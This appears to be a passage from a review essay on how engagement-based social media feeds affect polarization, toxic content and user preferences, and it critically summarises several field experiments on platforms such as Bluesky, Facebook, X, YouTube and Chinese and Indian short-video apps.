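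The engagement-based feed also led its users to think that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other more, particularly after the election. This doesn't show that the users themselves became more hostile. The survey asked about their own dislike of the other party as an exploratory question, but the study was probably too small to detect a realistic change. One referee in Brady and colleagues' peer review file warned that an early plan for 1,600 participants could detect effects of about 0.10 standard deviations, when a study of more than 17,000 people had found effects on affective polarization of only 0.03 to 0.06. The final sample was not much larger than planned.

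Although Bluesky users' perceptions changed, their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly within eight weeks, and hardly anyone engaged with toxic posts on any of the feeds. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports a different result from four experiments with simulated feeds. Engagement-based ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post moral, emotional and partisan content, and this was associated with stronger intentions to post it themselves.

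After the election, people on the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement-based feed did. Similarly, in the Twitter experiment *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose. But people who enjoy a feed more won't necessarily keep coming back to it. The Bluesky study could not properly measure whether a calmer feed would lose users, because participants had to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week.

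### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

Stray and Thorburn, two of the authors of the original essay, later helped to run a much larger experiment on existing platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

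- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also lowered insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval**, which Thorburn helped to build, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable.
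- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political views.

Across the five treatments, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The authors compare this to reversing two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, but the 1.5-degree change is statistically significant only at the 10% level on its own. All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, and those for Add News and the ranking that also lowered toxic posts were individually significant. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the treatments share a control group, so an unusual result in that group would affect all five estimates.

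The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Although a feed can make people a little less hostile, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants spent about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the recorded browser and about three on X. Stray and colleagues present the changes as averages across all five rankings, but the figures nearly match their separate results for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a fall of 0.12 on Reddit and a rise of 0.13 on X. Thorburn's ranking reduced time on X by half a minute.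 The claim that less polarizing feeds needn't reduce engagement may still be right, but it depends on the platform and the ranking.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely, but those who stayed may not be typical users. The extension worked only in Chrome on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. The authors therefore expect that changing every feed would have a larger effect.

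The experiment shows that ranking can affect how people feel about the other party, but none of the five groups had a feed that simply ignored engagement, so it doesn't show that the pursuit of engagement had made those feelings worse. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Tom Stafford took the results to suggest that the platforms' usual algorithms tend to polarize people. That doesn't follow, because adding constructive posts or reliable news could reduce hostility even if the usual feed had no effect on it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray attributes the contrast with the Meta studies to differences in the algorithms tested. One Meta study showed people more from the other side, which is different from choosing posts from the other side that might appeal to them.

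Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had already used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down on X. Seeing fewer of these posts for ten days made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party. Most participants in the newer experiment had used their altered feeds for three to four months by the final survey, yet the change was no larger. This gives no sign that such effects build up over time, but the comparison is rough. The newer experiment's 1.5-degree figure also reflects how people felt about their own party, and Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile posts on a single platform. The newer experiment also can't show whether its effect lasts, because the researchers ran the final survey before removing the extension.

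## Platform data on what users do

Platforms record what every user does, while surveys reach only the people who agree to answer them. But platform records are hard to interpret because the algorithm and the user respond to each other. As with the chess viewer in the first section, if someone watches more hostile videos than before, it could be because their tastes changed, because the algorithm began offering more of these videos, or because the person had liked them all along.

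Researchers can narrow this down by holding either the algorithm or the user constant. They can replace the algorithm's choices with random ones, change what people see without the platform registering it, or replace users with bots, which have no preferences.

### Random posts in place of a ranked feed

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reports an experiment with an Indian short-video platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the platform stopped matching posts to the tastes of 2 million randomly chosen users. Another 6 million kept the usual feed, which the platform optimizes for time spent. Users did not volunteer and did not know they were taking part. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi, during the first month.

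The software randomized the new feed by giving each treated user a random taste profile close to the average, so these users' feeds came to resemble an average user's. People whose feeds had been unusually hostile therefore saw fewer toxic posts, and people whose feeds had been mild saw more. A post counted as toxic if Google's Perspective software rated its text as sufficiently rude or disrespectful. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority.

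| Users, by how toxic their feed was before | Toxic posts viewed in a month, usual feed | Change in toxic posts viewed, random feed | Change in all posts viewed, random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic fifth | 10 | 3 more | No fall |
| Most toxic fifth | 38 | 49% fewer | 23% fewer |
| All users | 19 | 27% fewer | 14% fewer |

The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the 27% fall mainly to people more interested in toxic posts using the platform less. The paper's figures suggest that the change in the feed mattered at least as much. If the most exposed fifth of users had seen the same mix of posts as before but viewed 23% fewer posts overall, they would have viewed 23% fewer toxic posts, rather than 49% fewer.

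That group saw 49% fewer toxic posts but shared 34% fewer, so it shared a larger fraction of those it saw. Across all users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after viewing it rose by 18%. The least exposed fifth, who saw more toxic posts than before, did not share more of them.

People did not lose interest in hostile posts over a month of reduced supply, as they should have if their taste for such posts depended on a steady supply. The higher rate of sharing suggests that the taste was still there, but not necessarily that it had grown stronger, because someone who likes to forward one such post a day to a WhatsApp group can do so whether the feed offers two or five. The explanation Gauthier and colleagues propose for X, that people keep the accounts they followed, does not apply here because following matters little on this platform.

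A survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. But treated users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total exposure to hostile material may have fallen by less than this platform's records suggest. That possibility makes the experiment a weaker test of whether users would lose their taste for such material without it.

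Kalra represents users' resistance to the feed with a formula:

toxic fraction of shares = (toxic fraction of feed)^θ × (taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

Here θ measures how much the feed influences what people share, from 0 (they share according to their tastes alone) to 1 (their shares match the feed). The estimate is 0.16, so halving the toxic fraction of someone's feed would reduce the toxic fraction of their shares by only about 10%.

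This formula treats tastes as fixed, and the estimate assumes that each person's feed already matched their taste before the experiment began. The average user had opened their account in 2022, so they had probably seen personalized recommendations for months by then. If those recommendations had given someone a taste for hostile posts, the model would treat it as a taste they had always had. An experiment on how tastes form would have to randomize new users' feeds from their first day, but this one excluded anyone who joined after it started.

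### Bots that copied real viewers

An earlier study of YouTube has the same limitation. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) asked whether people watched partisan videos because YouTube recommended them. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel that recorded desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. Most of them watched far-right channels, and the rest watched almost entirely centrist news.

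For each person, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so the recommender had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed recommendations: one played the top video in the sidebar, one played a random video from the sidebar, and one played a random video from the homepage.

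On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, and it did not change over the 60 videos. Another experiment with viewers of far-left channels had similar results. People who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession also went on to watch more partisan content than the bots did, which suggests that the increase came from their own choices and not from the algorithm overreacting to the burst.

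In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to centrist videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. The recommendations therefore adapted fairly quickly, though the homepage changed more slowly for bots with longer far-right histories.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences mostly determine what they watch and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. They calculate preference by subtraction:

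preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

This is a reasonable way to estimate what would happen if a person let YouTube choose for them, but a poor way to find out where the person's own choices came from. Suppose that years of recommendations had moved a viewer from 1 to 6 on a ten-point scale of partisanship, and that YouTube's recommendations to them now average 5. The formula would give the viewer a preference of 1 for partisan content and make the recommender look like a moderating influence, even though it had caused the whole increase.

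The bots can't reveal an effect of this kind because they test only how engagement affects recommendations, which is the first link of the feedback loop. The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. YouTube says those changes cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody can now run the same test on the earlier version, which prompted most of the public concern about radicalization. And the bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, so a real viewer's recommendations might have developed differently.

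### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In both studies, the researchers concluded that users' behaviour reflected their existing tastes. Sometimes, though, behaviour changes and stays changed because the algorithm has learned something new about its users.

In late April 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms began a week-long campaign of short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

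The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more in the small hours and 2.18% more overall. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Only 18% of the treated group saw a reminder, as did 2% of the other group, so these averages include many people who never saw one. Among people who saw one because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% during the campaign week.

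Luo and colleagues argue that the clips corrected a mistake in the recommender, which had been showing some users less celebrity-related content than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on whether they liked it. The clips produced new responses, which the system used to update its estimates of each user's tastes. Its feeds then suited people better, so they stayed longer.

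Changes in the feeds offer some support for this. After the campaign, treated users' feeds contained a higher proportion of games, anime and sports, and a lower proportion of books, cars and news. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the experiment.

If this explanation is right, users wanted the same things throughout, and only the system's estimate of what they wanted changed. That would be hard to distinguish from an induced preference shift using usage records alone, because both would appear as heavier use, a different mix of videos and an effect that outlasted its cause.

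The evidence for the explanation is less clear than the evidence for the effect. The changes in the feed were small. Celebrity entertainment, for example, rose from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommended videos during the campaign week. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have seen more games and anime for that reason. The researchers expected the biggest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

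Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, including those that had little to do with celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They acknowledge that the clips may instead have made people like the platform more overall, although viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. People may also have got into the habit of staying up. Researchers could test this directly by preventing the algorithm from learning from some users' responses to the reminders and checking whether those users still stayed up late.

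### Hiding toxic posts without the platform noticing

With a browser extension, researchers can rule out a changed algorithm as the reason users behave differently. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install one for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded their activity for two weeks. Then, for about half of them, it hid any post or comment that at least three in ten people would be likely to call toxic, for six weeks. The recruitment materials never mentioned toxicity, and the extension usually removed a post in under half a second.

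The extension hid about 7% of the content the platforms served these users. It did so after each page had loaded and sent nothing back to the platform. The platforms kept serving almost equally toxic content to both groups, with average scores of 0.064 and 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithms had apparently not adjusted, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the users.

People who used a browser extension that hid toxic posts from them spent 9% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and 7% less on YouTube. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly. On Facebook, they also scrolled through 23% fewer posts and comments, even counting the hidden ones. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social and messaging sites, where the extension hid nothing.

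The average toxicity of the posts and comments they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no significant change on YouTube. These are large percentage drops from low starting levels, and the Facebook estimate is imprecise. The effects on engagement and writing were stronger among people who had seen more toxic content before the experiment.

This is good evidence that what people see affects how they behave. It is weaker evidence that the people themselves changed, because someone who sees fewer insults has fewer to answer. To test for a change in the people, researchers would need to restore the hidden posts and see whether the milder tone lasted. The final survey asked participants to rate the toxicity of seven statements, to check whether weeks without such posts had changed their sense of what was normal. The ratings did not differ between the groups, but only about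 half the participants answered, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

Kalra found that toxic sharing barely responds to the feed, but that experiment measured what people forward, whereas this one measured what they write. People choose what to forward partly with their friends in mind, while many of their comments are replies to something they have just read. What they write may therefore depend more on what the feed shows them.

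### What people click and what they say they want

The fall in use doesn't prove that people missed the hidden posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. Profanity alone had no such effect, and people found profane posts more entertaining than the clean versions. People may therefore click on hateful posts out of curiosity, even when they would rather not have seen them.

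The same gap appeared on Twitter in February 2023. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm chose for each of 806 US users and the first ten from each user's chronological feed. The study mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

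Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18. Of the algorithm's political tweets, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%.

Engagement is therefore a poor measure of what people want, at least for political content. But the experiment doesn't show that users' preferences had changed, because it compared two sets of tweets at one moment. Users may have had the same unwanted attraction to angry tweets for as long as they had been online, much like the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. They felt worse about the other side immediately after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the researchers say it is unclear whether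 such reactions add up to a lasting change in attitudes.

The researchers also re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user had wanted to see them. The resulting top ten contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's choices, mostly because users had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore reinforce people's existing views too, and those preferences may already reflect years of earlier feeds.
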